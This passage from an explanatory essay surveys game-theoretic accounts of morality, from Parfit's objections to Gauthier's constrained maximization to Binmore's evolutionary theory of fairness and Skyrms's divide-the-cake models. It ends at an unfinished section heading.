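Even if people can commit themselves in this way and benefit from doing so, Gauthier still needs the fourth step, that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit accepts that it may be rational to make oneself trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when the promiser would do better by breaking it.

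His main example concerns threats. Two people are alone on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One makes a habit of threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and succeeds in doing so. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The person being threatened had excellent reason to acquire the disposition, so by Gauthier's principle it is rational to refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in 1986.

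Gauthier later retreated to a weaker principle, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The threat-ignorer now knows that it did not, so Parfit changes the story. In the new version, the disposition saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was clearly good, and handing over the coconut would soon lead to freedom, yet even the weaker principle implies that it is rational to refuse and be killed.

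Gauthier could avoid this objection by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still makes one's life go better. The threat-ignorer could then rationally hand over the coconut. But this would ruin Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits Adam while he and Eve are negotiating, because she would not deal with him otherwise. Once she has done her part, if he can break his promise quickly and in secret, he would be better off losing the disposition for just long enough to do so, and the revised principle would allow him to break it.

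Gauthier might reply that a trustworthy person cannot switch off the disposition to keep agreements. Parfit thinks this may be false, and that it would not help Gauthier even if it were true. If the threat-ignorer tried to hand over the coconut and could not bring himself to do it, we might pity him, but we would not call his refusal rational.

In another of Parfit's examples, based on one by the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats have no effect on him and the robber has no reason to stay. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier pointed out that such behaviour might be useful, since it could convince the robber that the man is insane. So Parfit adds that the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what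 it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational, because it results from a disposition that is good for the man to have.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory of rationality rather than the standard one. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful without being true, and borrows Gauthier's example of a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded the belief that an act is rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie, people would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Under the standard theory, as under Gauthier's, people should become trustworthy if they can and if this is best for them. The theories differ only on whether the acts that follow are rational.

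The dispute is about more than a word, even though both theories might produce a man who keeps his promises. The Foole asks what reason he has to keep the agreement now that the other side has performed. Parfit answers that he may have none, although he would have been wise to make himself into someone who does not ask. This is a weaker conclusion than Gauthier wanted.

### Keeping promises without carrying out threats

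Parfit's examples differ from an ordinary agreement in how the agent fares when he acts on his disposition. The threat-ignorer will die if he acts on his, and would have been better off without it at that moment. When Adam keeps his word to Eve, he gets 2, which is less than the 3 he could take by breaking it but more than the 1 he would have got if she had never trusted him.

Gauthier used this difference in 1994 to revise his theory. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, compares the revised theory with one that Gauthier published in 1984 in his work on nuclear deterrence. A government might be able to reduce the risk of a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating would just add to the death toll, which it most wants to keep down. In 1984 Gauthier held that if forming the intention was the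 government's best bet, then retaliating was rational even after the threat had failed. By 1994 he held instead that it is rational to act on an intention only if one expects to end up better off than if one had never formed it. Adam meets this condition, but a government whose threat has failed does not.

The new test rules out some promises as well as nuclear threats. Suppose, following an example of MacIntosh, that if Adam commits himself fully to cooperating, Eve will cooperate with a probability of 80 per cent. She moves first, and his commitment holds whatever she does. With the original payoffs, Adam can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0, or 1.6, if he makes the commitment, compared with 1 if he doesn't. Gauthier's 1994 theory nevertheless forbids it, because if Eve defects, Adam will have to cooperate anyway and will get 0. This conflicts with Gauthier's reason for recommending the theory,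 which was that it would make people's lives go better, since the commitment would do that on average.

MacIntosh finds a deeper problem in both versions, which he calls the reversion problem. Once Adam's intention to cooperate has persuaded Eve to cooperate, he no longer needs it. He still has his original desires, and he would now best satisfy them by forming a new intention, to defect. Under each of Gauthier's theories, he should then act on the new intention. If Eve can foresee this, she will not cooperate to begin with. Adam has no cause to regret having made the agreement, because it gives him 2 rather than the 1 he would otherwise have got, but he could still get 3 by defecting.

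### Agreements that nobody made

Parfit's examples all concern dispositions that someone has actually acquired. Gauthier requires more, because he wants people to keep to terms that they would have accepted in a hypothetical bargain but never did accept. Even if it is rational to keep the agreements one has made, it does not follow that it is rational to keep those one *would* have made.

Suppose a film producer would have paid Adam a million dollars to promise to shave his head on his fiftieth birthday. Adam would have agreed, and it would have been rational to do so. But the producer never made the offer, so Adam has no reason to shave his head. For almost any act, however pointless, we can invent an offer that would have made it rational to promise to do it. Gauthier must therefore explain why the agreement he describes should influence people who never made it, when other imaginary agreements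 should not.

In 2013 Gauthier answered that living by such terms brings a society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. Many people would find that attractive, but it gives no reason to someone who does not care whether society is voluntary. A better answer for Gauthier may be that conditional cooperators need a shared standard to predict each other, and the hypothetical bargain supplies one. Adam would then have a reason to follow it because the people around him cooperate only with those who do. But he would have the same reason to follow whatever standard those people used, even if they demanded 90 per cent of the gains from his work, as long as he could find no better partners.

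### Changing what people want

In the 1989 paper, MacIntosh argues that Gauthier must choose between two accounts of a disposition. It might be a mechanism, such as a deep habit, that makes Adam cooperate whatever he wants at the time. Then Adam is constrained, but it is hard to see his cooperation as the free and rational choice Gauthier says it is. Or the disposition might be a change in Adam's preferences, so that he comes to value cooperating with people who share this preference. Then his cooperation is voluntary and rational in the ordinary sense, but he is no longer holding himself back from what he most wants.

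MacIntosh thinks Gauthier should choose the change in preferences. Suppose Adam comes to value cooperation with people like himself enough to add 2 to his payoff when he cooperates with Eve. He now gets 4 for cooperating with her and 3 for defecting, so he is not tempted to cheat. The change was worthwhile even by his old preferences, because without it he would have got 1 and with it he gets an outcome he used to value at 2. This avoids the reversion problem, because by the time Adam acts he no longer has the desires that would give him a reason to revert.

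In the 2013 paper, MacIntosh makes this a general theory of rationality, on which people should change their desires whenever doing so would best satisfy the desires they already have. A fully rational person would not need hypnosis or a pill, because their desires would change just as their beliefs do when they see new evidence. This comparison is open to doubt, because evidence bears on whether a belief is true, whereas the only reason for Adam to adopt his new preference is that it is useful. Gauthier's own example of the demon shows how different truth and usefulness are. MacIntosh could reply that desires are neither true nor false, so they can be judged only by their usefulness. Even so, few people can make themselves want something merely by noticing that wanting it would be useful.

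MacIntosh's theory also implies the conclusion that Gauthier abandoned in 1994, that a government can act rationally in launching its missiles after deterrence has failed. If it is useful to want to retaliate, a rational government will come to want it, and will then be rational to do it. MacIntosh accepts this. He also gives up Gauthier's idea of morality as an internal constraint, since Adam keeps his word because he wants to. With their new preferences, Adam and Eve are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Binmore says the same about decent people who cooperate. Someone whose preferences failed to change would still have no reason to keep their word.

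### Asking what we should do

The economist Robert Sugden reads constrained maximization as a form of team reasoning. An ordinary maximizer asks what she should do given what the others will do, while a team reasoner asks, "What should we do?" and then does her part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve would see that they each do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and each would cooperate as their share of the joint plan. Some of Gauthier's wording in 1986 fits this reading. He wrote that a constrained maximizer seeks to maximize her utility "given not the strategies but the utilities" of the people she deals with.

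Team reasoning also helps with a simpler game from the 1983 lecture. Adam and Eve each show one side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. They win money if the sides match, and more if both show heads. Adam should show whichever side he expects Eve to show. Eve is in the same position, so neither can decide by best replies alone, though nearly everyone would show heads. To solve this, Gauthier adds a requirement that egoists coordinate on the better equilibrium when each would lose by failing to. A team reasoner needs no extra rule, since heads is obviously what *they* should show. By the same reasoning, a team reasoner would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

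On this reading, the rationality of Adam's cooperation does not depend on a disposition he chose earlier, so Parfit's examples do not count against it. However, the reading no longer starts from the individual. Adam may ask why he should think as a member of a team when he could get 3 by leaving it. If the answer is that team reasoners get more cooperation from other people, Gauthier is again relying on the claim that it is rational to act on whatever way of reasoning is advantageous to have. Gauthier could answer instead that Adam and Eve simply are a team, but this will persuade only people who already see themselves as team members, which the Foole does not.

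### Gauthier's later theory of rational cooperation

By 2013 Gauthier had stopped trying to show that maximizers have reason to constrain themselves. He now rejected the orthodox theory of rational choice, on which an act is rational only if it is a best reply to what others are expected to do. Hurley quotes him as calling this requirement a "dogma" and its advice in the Prisoner's Dilemma an "unwarranted counsel of despair". In his new theory, rational people seek Pareto-optimal outcomes, so cooperation is the rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gauthier thought it implausible that people could interact in a fully rational way and still miss a chance to make some of them better off without making the others worse off.

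This removes the fourth step and its problems. Adam no longer needs to justify his act by pointing to a disposition. But the new theory seems to assume what Gauthier had tried to prove in the old one. In the 1983 lecture, he warned that a group's failure to get the best available outcome does not show that any one member has chosen badly. An orthodox theorist can now use the same point against him. Adam and Eve miss out on benefits in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of what they do together, and neither could have done better by changing only their own action.

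In his last essays, Gauthier tried to make the new standard less arbitrary by comparing morality with friendship. According to Hurley, he argued that a person moved only by their own benefit cannot be a true friend, and so misses the benefits of friendship. A true friend treats certain facts, such as a friend's need for help, as reasons in themselves. Similarly, a true cooperator treats having made a promise as a reason to keep it. On this view, personal benefit becomes one source of reasons among several. People can use it to assess whether a practice like promising is worth having, but they do not use it to decide whether to keep each promise.

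This is probably closer to how trustworthy people think than anything in the 1986 book. It also changes whom Gauthier can hope to convince. In 1983 he claimed to start from the egoist's own premises and show that they led to morality. With the later theory, he can tell egoists that they are missing something valuable, as one might tell a person who has no friends. An egoist who agreed, and then held someone else's unguarded purse, would have a reason to return it only if he had already come to see his promise as a reason.

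## Binmore on fairness as a way of choosing among stable arrangements

Binmore thinks Gauthier made the problem harder than it is by asking how rational people could cooperate in a game they play only once. But someone who finds a neighbour's purse usually has to go on living next to that neighbour. Binmore calls all of people's repeated dealings with each other the game of life. Its rules are limits that nobody can break, such as the laws of physics and the technology of the time. Laws and promises are not rules of this game, because people can break them.

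### Cooperation in a repeated game

Suppose Adam and Eve play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, without knowing which round will be the last. Each uses what Binmore calls the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then always defect. While both cooperate, each gets 2 per round. If Adam defects, he gets 3 in that round and at most 1 in every later round, because Eve will never cooperate again.

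Whether defecting pays depends on how much Adam cares about later rounds. Let *d* be the weight he puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is low if he is impatient or if the game is likely to end soon. The round after next has a weight of *d*², and so on. His total payoffs are then:

cooperating: 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − *d*)

defecting: 3 + *d* + *d*² + … = 3 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

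Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever *d* is at least 1/2. If Adam and Eve are otherwise patient, an even chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. They do not have to like each other, read each other's dispositions or hold back from doing what is best for themselves.

Real retaliation is rarely this harsh. Binmore's example of a grim strategy is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones to examine without a contract and permanently exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. Friends and neighbours use much smaller penalties, partly because they or their relatives may be the next to offend. They greet the offender a little more gruffly or turn a shoulder slightly away, often without noticing that they are punishing anyone.

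### The folk theorem

The threat of retaliation can also sustain unequal arrangements. Suppose Adam defects in every third round while Eve cooperates, and both cooperate in the other rounds. Adam averages 7/3 per round and Eve 4/3. Eve would prefer an equal arrangement, but if she defects, Adam will defect from then on and she will get only 1 per round. This arrangement requires more patience than the equal one. Eve is most tempted to defect in the round just before Adam exploits her, and she will keep cooperating only if she values the next round's payoff at least about 0.83 times as much as the current one's. If she is patient enough, Adam can exploit her in almost half of all rounds, which leaves her with an average barely above 1.

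The folk theorem generalizes this result. A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when the others try to keep that payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. Any pattern of play that gives every player a higher average payoff than their minimax can be sustained as a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough, because they can hold anyone who departs from it to the minimax payoff. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it for years before anyone wrote it out.

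Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life and the Shadow of the Future*, explains that the theorem in its basic form requires that everyone see what everyone else does and that there be no known last round. If Adam and Eve know that round 100 is the last, they will both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they will defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

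Human lives are finite, so Skyrms asks whether cooperation can survive a fixed end. It can if people cannot reason through many steps, if they settle for strategies that are nearly the best available, or if they are unsure whether others are rational. He thinks limited reasoning fits Binmore's project fairly well. If cooperation depended on uncertainty about others' rationality, choosing a morality would partly mean choosing what people believe about each other, which Skyrms compares to planning a propaganda campaign.

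Binmore asks which of the many possible forms of cooperation people will settle on. People face small versions of this question all day, such as who goes through a door first or how much each guest takes when there isn't enough of a dish for everyone. Almost any answer is better than a quarrel, although people often disagree about which is best. A leader could decide, but Binmore argues that our foraging ancestors had no leaders. He concludes that evolution gave them a sense of fairness instead, and that they followed it for much the same reason that the French drive on the right, which is that each person does better by following the same convention as everyone else.

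### From sharing food to the original position

Binmore thinks that when people settle such matters fairly, they behave roughly as if they had bargained in Rawls's original position, without knowing who they would turn out to be. This seems a strange ability for evolution to produce, so he describes how it could have developed in small steps from sharing food.

Vampire bats show how sharing could begin. A bat that goes about sixty hours without blood is likely to die, and a hungry bat begs from its roostmates. Bats share even with unrelated roostmates, and are much more likely to help one that has helped them before. They are in effect insuring each other against hunger, and their repeated interaction enforces the arrangement as a legal contract would.

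Suppose now that Adam and Eve forage separately and want a similar arrangement. On any day one of them may come home with food and the other with nothing, and neither knows in advance which. To agree on how much the lucky one should give, each has to imagine being lucky and being unlucky. This is close to the original position. But in the original position Adam has to imagine that he might turn out to be Eve, which is impossible, whereas here he imagines bad luck that he really might have tomorrow.

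Binmore thinks people first came to compare their own situation with someone else's within the family. Under a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, animals should care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share, so that a full cousin counts for one eighth as much as oneself. Weighing a cousin's hunger against one's own requires such a comparison. People could then have extended the habit to strangers by mistake, treating a newcomer to the group as a relative. Most such mistakes would have been harmful and died out. But where the mistaken behaviour happened to be an equilibrium among strangers too, it could last.

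Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, compares people who share in this way to motorcyclists, who solve hard control problems without knowing any mathematics. He does not suppose that anyone consciously works out a bargain behind a veil of ignorance. The account is still largely conjecture, and it shows only that the ability could have arisen without any improbable leap.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

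To choose between being Adam in one situation and Eve in another, people need what Binmore calls empathetic preferences. For example, someone might prefer being Eve with a fig leaf to being Adam with an apple, knowing that Eve is modest and Adam likes apples. Such preferences differ from sympathy because a person can use Eve's tastes to judge how good an outcome is for her without caring whether she gets it. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a consistent set of these preferences amounts to a rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's.

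Binmore expresses this rate through two positive numbers, *w*A for Adam and *w*E for Eve, which he calls social indices. Only their ratio matters. They enter into two rules for sharing:

- The egalitarian rule makes Adam's gain over the disagreement point, divided by *w*A, equal to Eve's gain divided by *w*E.
- The utilitarian rule makes the sum of Adam's payoff divided by *w*A and Eve's payoff divided by *w*E as large as possible.

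An example from Binmore's book *Natural Justice* (2005), which Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, reproduces, shows how the rules differ. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places matter most:

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Which rule selects it when the indices are equal |
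|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Egalitarian: both gain 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Nash bargaining solution: the product of the gains is largest |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | Utilitarian: the sum of the payoffs is largest |

A high index helps a person under the egalitarian rule and hurts them under the utilitarian one. If Adam's index doubles, the egalitarian rule selects place 8, which is now the closest to balance, and his payoff rises from 28 to 40. The utilitarian rule now counts each of his units for half as much, so it selects place 3, where he gets 16 and Eve gets 34.

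Binmore believes that the general method of judging fairness is part of human biology, and that each culture supplies its own indices. He compares this with language, on the view that all languages share a deep structure even though children in different countries learn different ones. People learn the indices by copying those around them whom they admire, usually without noticing. He can therefore hold that there is one human sense of fairness even though societies disagree widely about who deserves what.

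### Why enforcement changes the shares

Harsanyi and Rawls both used the original position, but Harsanyi derived a utilitarian rule from it, while Rawls derived one that puts the worst-off first. Binmore thinks Harsanyi reasoned correctly from their shared assumptions, including that people are bound by what they would have agreed to behind the veil of ignorance. Binmore rejects that assumption and argues that the right rule depends on whether anyone can enforce the agreement.

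The meeting example shows roughly how this works. Suppose Adam and Eve's indices are equal, and each imagines having an even chance of turning out to be Adam or Eve. Place 8 gives an average gain of 26, and place 6 gives 24. If an outside power will enforce their agreement, both should choose place 8. When the veil lifts, whoever is Eve gains only 16 and has to accept it.

Without an outside power, Eve can refuse to go and demand that they return to the veil, since a fresh draw would give her an even chance of gaining 36. An agreement on place 8 will therefore not last. At place 6 both gain 24, so neither has a reason to want the other's role. Binmore concludes that agreements people have to police themselves lead to egalitarian shares. He thinks Rawls came close to the right answer but was wrong to reach it by departing from the standard theory of decision under uncertainty, when he could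 have relied on his own worry that people may be unable to live with what they agreed to.

Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, points out that this argument applies only to people who can leave. A discontented forager could do so, but a slave could not. He suggests that this may explain why many societies between the beginning of farming and the industrial age were so unequal.

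Binmore's account of enforcement raises a further difficulty. He counts strong peer pressure as an outside power, which would lead to utilitarian norms. In 2001 he accepted that his theory's agreement with experiments on fairness might be a coincidence unless prehistoric bands were so anarchic that any two people had to police their own agreements. Yet in the 2007 lecture he says that foragers share food mainly because the rest of the group will punish them if they don't. He could reply that the group is not an outside power, because its members are also players in the game. But he would then have to explain why he treats peer pressure as an outside power in his argument about utilitarian norms.

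### How fairness comes to follow bargaining power

Adam and Eve cannot apply the egalitarian rule until they know their social indices. Binmore argues that cultural evolution changes these indices until the fair outcome matches the Nash bargaining solution, which he takes to be what rational people would reach if each used whatever bargaining power they had.

Suppose Adam and Eve catch 12 fish a day together and none if they work apart, and that their utility is the number of fish they eat. Adam lives by the water, but Eve lives inland and half of her fish spoil on the way home, so she uses up two fish from the catch for each one she eats. If *A* and *E* are the numbers they eat, the best they can do is *A* + 2*E* = 12, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The product of their gains is largest when Adam eats 6 and Eve eats 3. By Binmore's argument, custom will come to weight their gains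 2 to 1, and people will regard 6 and 3 as fair.

Then Eve learns to salt her fish, and none spoil. The frontier becomes *A* + *E* = 12. Custom still gives Adam twice as much as Eve, so he now eats 8 and she eats 4, whereas plain bargaining would give them 6 each.

| | Indices, Adam to Eve | Fair outcome | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Eve has salt** | 2 to 1 | 6 and 3 | 6 and 3 |
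| **Just after** | 2 to 1 | 8 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
| **After the indices have drifted** | 1 to 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

Binmore expects the indices to drift until the two outcomes agree again. This might happen because people in Eve's position could get more than 4 by bargaining hard, and others would copy those who did.

The lag can also protect the weaker party. If the salt later ran out, equal indices would give Adam and Eve 4 fish each, although bargaining would give Adam 6 and Eve 3. Eve would then do better under the custom until the indices drifted back to 2 to 1.

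When the disagreement point changes, the fair outcome adjusts without any drift. Suppose Eve still has salt, the indices are equal, and Adam finds a way to catch 4 fish on his own. Only 8 fish now count as gains from cooperation. The fair outcome and the bargaining outcome both immediately become 8 fish for Adam and 4 for Eve.

In the long run, Binmore's fairness gives people what their bargaining power would have given them anyway. Comparing Adam's gains with Eve's ultimately has no independent effect on the outcome, because the Nash solution does not depend on such comparisons. Fairness does make a difference while custom is adjusting to a change in circumstances, and it saves people from having to bargain over every division.

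Binmore accepts this, saying that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power, not as a substitute for it. But the result is far from what most people mean by egalitarian. Ślepowroński cites the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, who objected that Rawls designed the original position to keep status and power out of judgements of justice, whereas Binmore's indices allow them to influence those judgements.

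Sugden, in his comments on Binmore's lecture, doubts that people use anything so elaborate. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrived first usually goes first. They follow this rule because they expect others to, and they resent people who break it, without imagining any bargain. Adam and Eve might likewise have learned to split the catch in half. They would then eat 6 and 3 before Eve has salt and 6 each afterwards, with no lag and no weighing of gains. Binmore agrees that norms develop gradually through cultural evolution, but maintains that fairness norms share a structure other conventions lack. The fishing example suggests a test, because the two accounts give different predictions for what happens just after the salt arrives.

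### Whether cooperation is stable in larger groups

In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, the economist Herbert Gintis (2006) argues that the equilibria of the folk theorem, the foundation of Binmore's theory, lack dynamic stability when a game has several players. A population may therefore never reach such an equilibrium, or may not return to it after a disturbance. Gintis calls Binmore's dependence on the theorem "more tactical than strategic", which implies that other parts of the theory could survive without it.

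Bowles and Gintis (2007), in *Cooperation*, explain why it is harder to punish defectors by withdrawing cooperation in larger groups. In a pair, Eve can punish Adam by withdrawing her cooperation, but in a group of 20 who all contribute to a common good, a member who stops contributing in order to punish one defector also hurts the 18 others. Mistakes make this worse. If each member accidentally fails to contribute 5 per cent of the time, a pair will see an apparent defection in about 10 per cent of rounds, but a group of 20 will see at least one in about 64 per cent. In simulations where each contribution produced twice what the contributor gave up and members made mistakes 4 per cent of the time, fewer than half contributed in groups of four and fewer than a fifth in groups of six.

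Competition between groups can also gradually eliminate punishment. Bowles and Gintis imagine firms whose profits depend on cooperation among their staff. A firm in which everyone stops cooperating after a single lapse will do worse than one that overlooks one lapse, which will do worse than one that overlooks two. As firms copy their more profitable rivals, the punishments that deterred slacking disappear.

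Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, give a partial answer. They begin with a group whose members all stop contributing as soon as anyone else does. Defectors cannot invade this group, but more tolerant cooperators can, because strict and tolerant members behave alike and earn the same as long as nobody defects. Tolerant members may then become common by chance, which allows defectors to exploit them. Occasional mistakes prevent this, because when someone accidentally fails to contribute, the strict members stop contributing while a tolerant member continues alone and earns less than they do. Choi and Huhh prove that the strict strategy is then evolutionarily stable, provided that mistakes are rare and the game is very likely to continue.

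But a stable strategy need not produce much cooperation. In their model, a single mistake ends cooperation in a group of strict members. If a group of 20 has a 96 per cent chance of playing another round after each one, cooperation lasts 25 rounds on average when nobody makes a mistake. If each member makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds, it lasts fewer than five on average.

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore replies that Gintis asks for the wrong kind of stability. His work with the economist Larry Samuelson suggests that a population can drift for long periods among equilibria that all give the same payoffs. He also denies that watching and punishing others is a burden in a small community. He says his neighbours in a village enjoyed keeping track of his comings and goings. People who stay friendly with an outcast risk becoming outcasts themselves, so they have a reason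 to join in the punishment. In *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* (2006), the philosopher Don Ross also defends Binmore, arguing that Gintis ignores how Binmore's approach to human evolution takes scale into account.

These replies are fairly strong for small bands. Bowles and Gintis's calculations assume that people can punish only by withdrawing cooperation from everyone, but villagers can snub one person and go on helping the rest. The replies are much weaker for cities and nations, where people often cannot tell who cheated. Gintis explains cooperation by saying that people evolved to reward cooperators and punish cheats even when this leaves them worse off, but Binmore thinks the experimental evidence does not support this explanation.

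Seabright argues that Binmore faces a dilemma even in small bands. If foragers watched each other closely enough to deter every cheat, they could have settled their shares by ordinary bargaining, and a sense of fairness would have given them no advantage. If they watched less closely, determined cheats would have made many forms of cooperation impossible. Binmore replies that fairness evolved before language had developed far enough for anyone to negotiate, so creatures that could watch each other closely might still have been unable to discuss terms. This answers the dilemma, but it places the origin of fairness in a period for which there is very little evidence.

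### Whether the theory supports reform

Binmore hopes that people can use their everyday sense of fairness to settle larger questions about how to organize society. Ślepowroński argues in the journal *Œconomia* that Binmore's theory undermines this hope even if its account of evolution is correct.

Binmore repeatedly criticizes others for taking norms outside the settings in which they evolved, and in 1994 he called it "highly misleading to generalize from the social arrangements of small close-knit groups". Yet he proposes that whole nations use a method that evolved for sharing food in small bands. Foragers mostly ate what they found within days, and rules that suited them might greatly impoverish a society that stores and invests. If so, people would have to choose between fairness and prosperity, and Binmore's theory offers no way to decide.

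Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore never shows that fairness works better than the alternatives. Prices coordinate millions of strangers who know nothing about each other's preferences. Hierarchies, legal systems and reputations also coordinate people, and in emergencies societies usually turn to a chain of command. Ślepowroński proposes that local communities and professional associations rely on fairness, while markets and central authorities handle the tasks fairness is unsuited to.

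Binmore could accept much of this. He says that bargaining often replaces fairness in modern commercial life, and he recommends fairness for large problems that direct negotiation seems unable to solve. He also tells reformers to ask which arrangements would be stable before asking which would be best. His main point about reform is that people will not accept a change as fair if its burdens and benefits seem unfair by their existing standards. This gives reformers a reason to study those standards even if markets or officials do most of the coordinating. But it does not show that a large society can rely on them, and Binmore has not compared fairness with other methods, as Ślepowroński asks.

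Ślepowroński takes a related worry from the economist Cyril Hédoin, that people who learn where their ideas of fairness come from may stop respecting them. Binmore could reply that drivers keep to the right even though they know the rule is arbitrary. But drivers can know this and still follow the rule because nobody much minds which side it is. Eve has good reason to mind that she eats 4 fish while Adam eats 8. If she learns that the custom reflects how much of her food used to spoil, she has an argument for changing it.

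The drift of the indices also limits what reformers can achieve by argument alone. Suppose half of Eve's fish still spoiled, but her neighbours became convinced that her gains should count as much as Adam's. Adam and Eve would then eat 4 fish each, and Eve would be better off while the new custom lasted. But bargaining power would still favour 6 for Adam and 3 for Eve, and on Binmore's account custom would gradually drift back towards that split. Reformers who wanted a lasting improvement would have to change Eve's bargaining position, for instance by giving her salt.

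## Skyrms on how equal sharing can evolve

Binmore's foragers arrive at fair shares through imagined bargains and learned weights. Skyrms asks how close a population could come to fair shares without either, if people copied whichever way of bargaining was most successful. His main model, divide-the-cake, is the bargaining problem in which each player makes one final demand. Adam and Eve find a cake that neither has any special claim to, and a referee eats it if their demands add up to more than the whole.

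### Why reasoning does not single out the equal split

Nearly everyone who plays this game demands half, but game theory alone can't explain why. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) describe two players who together demand too much. Adam demands 90 per cent because he expects Eve to demand 10, and Eve demands 75 because she expects Adam to demand 25. Both get nothing, yet neither has made a mistake in logic, since each can justify their guess about the other by a further guess. Even correct guesses needn't lead to an equal split, because any two demands that add up to 100 are in equilibrium.

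A veil of ignorance may not lead the players to an equal split. Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract*, supposes that Adam and Eve choose a division and a fair coin then decides who gets which share, roughly as in Harsanyi's version of the original position. If they care only about how much cake they get on average, a split of 99 to 1 is as good as an even one, because both give an average of 50. Rawls's players would choose the even split, because they make the worst share as large as possible. Skyrms asks why both players should be so pessimistic, when the coin cannot give both of them the smaller share.

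In Skyrms's model, each player has a fixed demand and meets partners at random from a large population, so a demand's success doesn't depend on who makes it. Skyrms calls this the Darwinian veil of ignorance. If everyone demands 60 per cent, they all get nothing, and a newcomer who asks for 35 does better. If everyone demands 30, a newcomer who asks for 40 does better. The only shared demands that a lone newcomer can't improve on are 50 and 100. But a few newcomers who ask for 45 can easily upset a population in which everyone demands 100, because they will occasionally meet each other and get what they ask for, while everyone else gets nothing.

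So if a single demand takes over the population, it will be half. But a population can also settle into a mixture of demands.

### How greedy and modest players can coexist

Skyrms uses the replicator dynamics to model change. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, and those that earn less become less common. In the simplest version, a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. Biologists developed the model to study reproduction, but it also fits a society in which people imitate others in proportion to their success.

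Suppose that modest players demand 1/3 of the cake, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. Let *m* be the share of modest players in the population and *g* the share of greedy ones. The average payoffs are:

modest: 1/3

fair: (1 − *g*) ÷ 2

greedy: 2*m* ÷ 3

Modest players always get what they ask for. Fair players get nothing when they meet greedy ones, and greedy players get something only when they meet modest ones.

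If a third of the population starts with each demand, modest and fair players both earn 1/3, while greedy players earn 2/9. In the next generation, greedy players fall to 25 per cent of the population and the others rise to 37.5 per cent each. Fair players now meet greedy ones less often, so their payoff rises to 0.375, the highest of the three, and they eventually take over.

Now suppose the population starts with 50 per cent modest, 40 per cent greedy and 10 per cent fair players. Modest and greedy players earn 1/3 each on average and fair players only 0.3, so fair players die out. The population ends up half modest and half greedy, with everyone averaging 1/3. A newcomer who demands half gets it only when she meets a modest player, so she averages 1/4 and her demand does not spread.

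This outcome is wasteful as well as unequal. When two modest players meet, they leave a third of the cake unclaimed, and when two greedy players meet, they get nothing. Everyone would be better off if they all demanded half, but nobody gains by being the first to do it.

How often a population gets stuck like this depends on the basins of attraction. The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. Alexander and Skyrms estimated the basins for a game in which two players divide ten dimes, by running the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points:

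| Final population | Share of starting points |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 dimes | 62.2% |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27.5% |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8.8% |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1.5% |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | under 0.1% |

The population evolved to split equally from between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points, whether the players divided quarters, dimes or pennies. From the remaining 37 to 43 per cent, it usually settled on the nearest alternative, such as 49 and 51 when there were a hundred pennies. Equal sharing therefore often fails to evolve. The percentages also depend on the assumption that every starting mixture of demands is equally likely, and nobody knows what demands early humans started with. Skyrms accepts that the model is not a strong explanation at this point.

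One way to strengthen the explanation of equal sharing is to let people occasionally try a different demand at random. The economist Peyton Young showed that if such experiments are rare enough, the population will spend nearly all its time at the equal split in the very long run. But Alexander and Skyrms doubt that this explains much, because the wait could be enormous. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of 4 and 6, about 3,333 people demand 6. To tip the population towards equality, 1,334 of those people would have to try demanding 5 at the same time. If one person in a hundred experimented in each generation, only about 33 of the people demanding 6 would try something else.

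### How correlation helps the equal split

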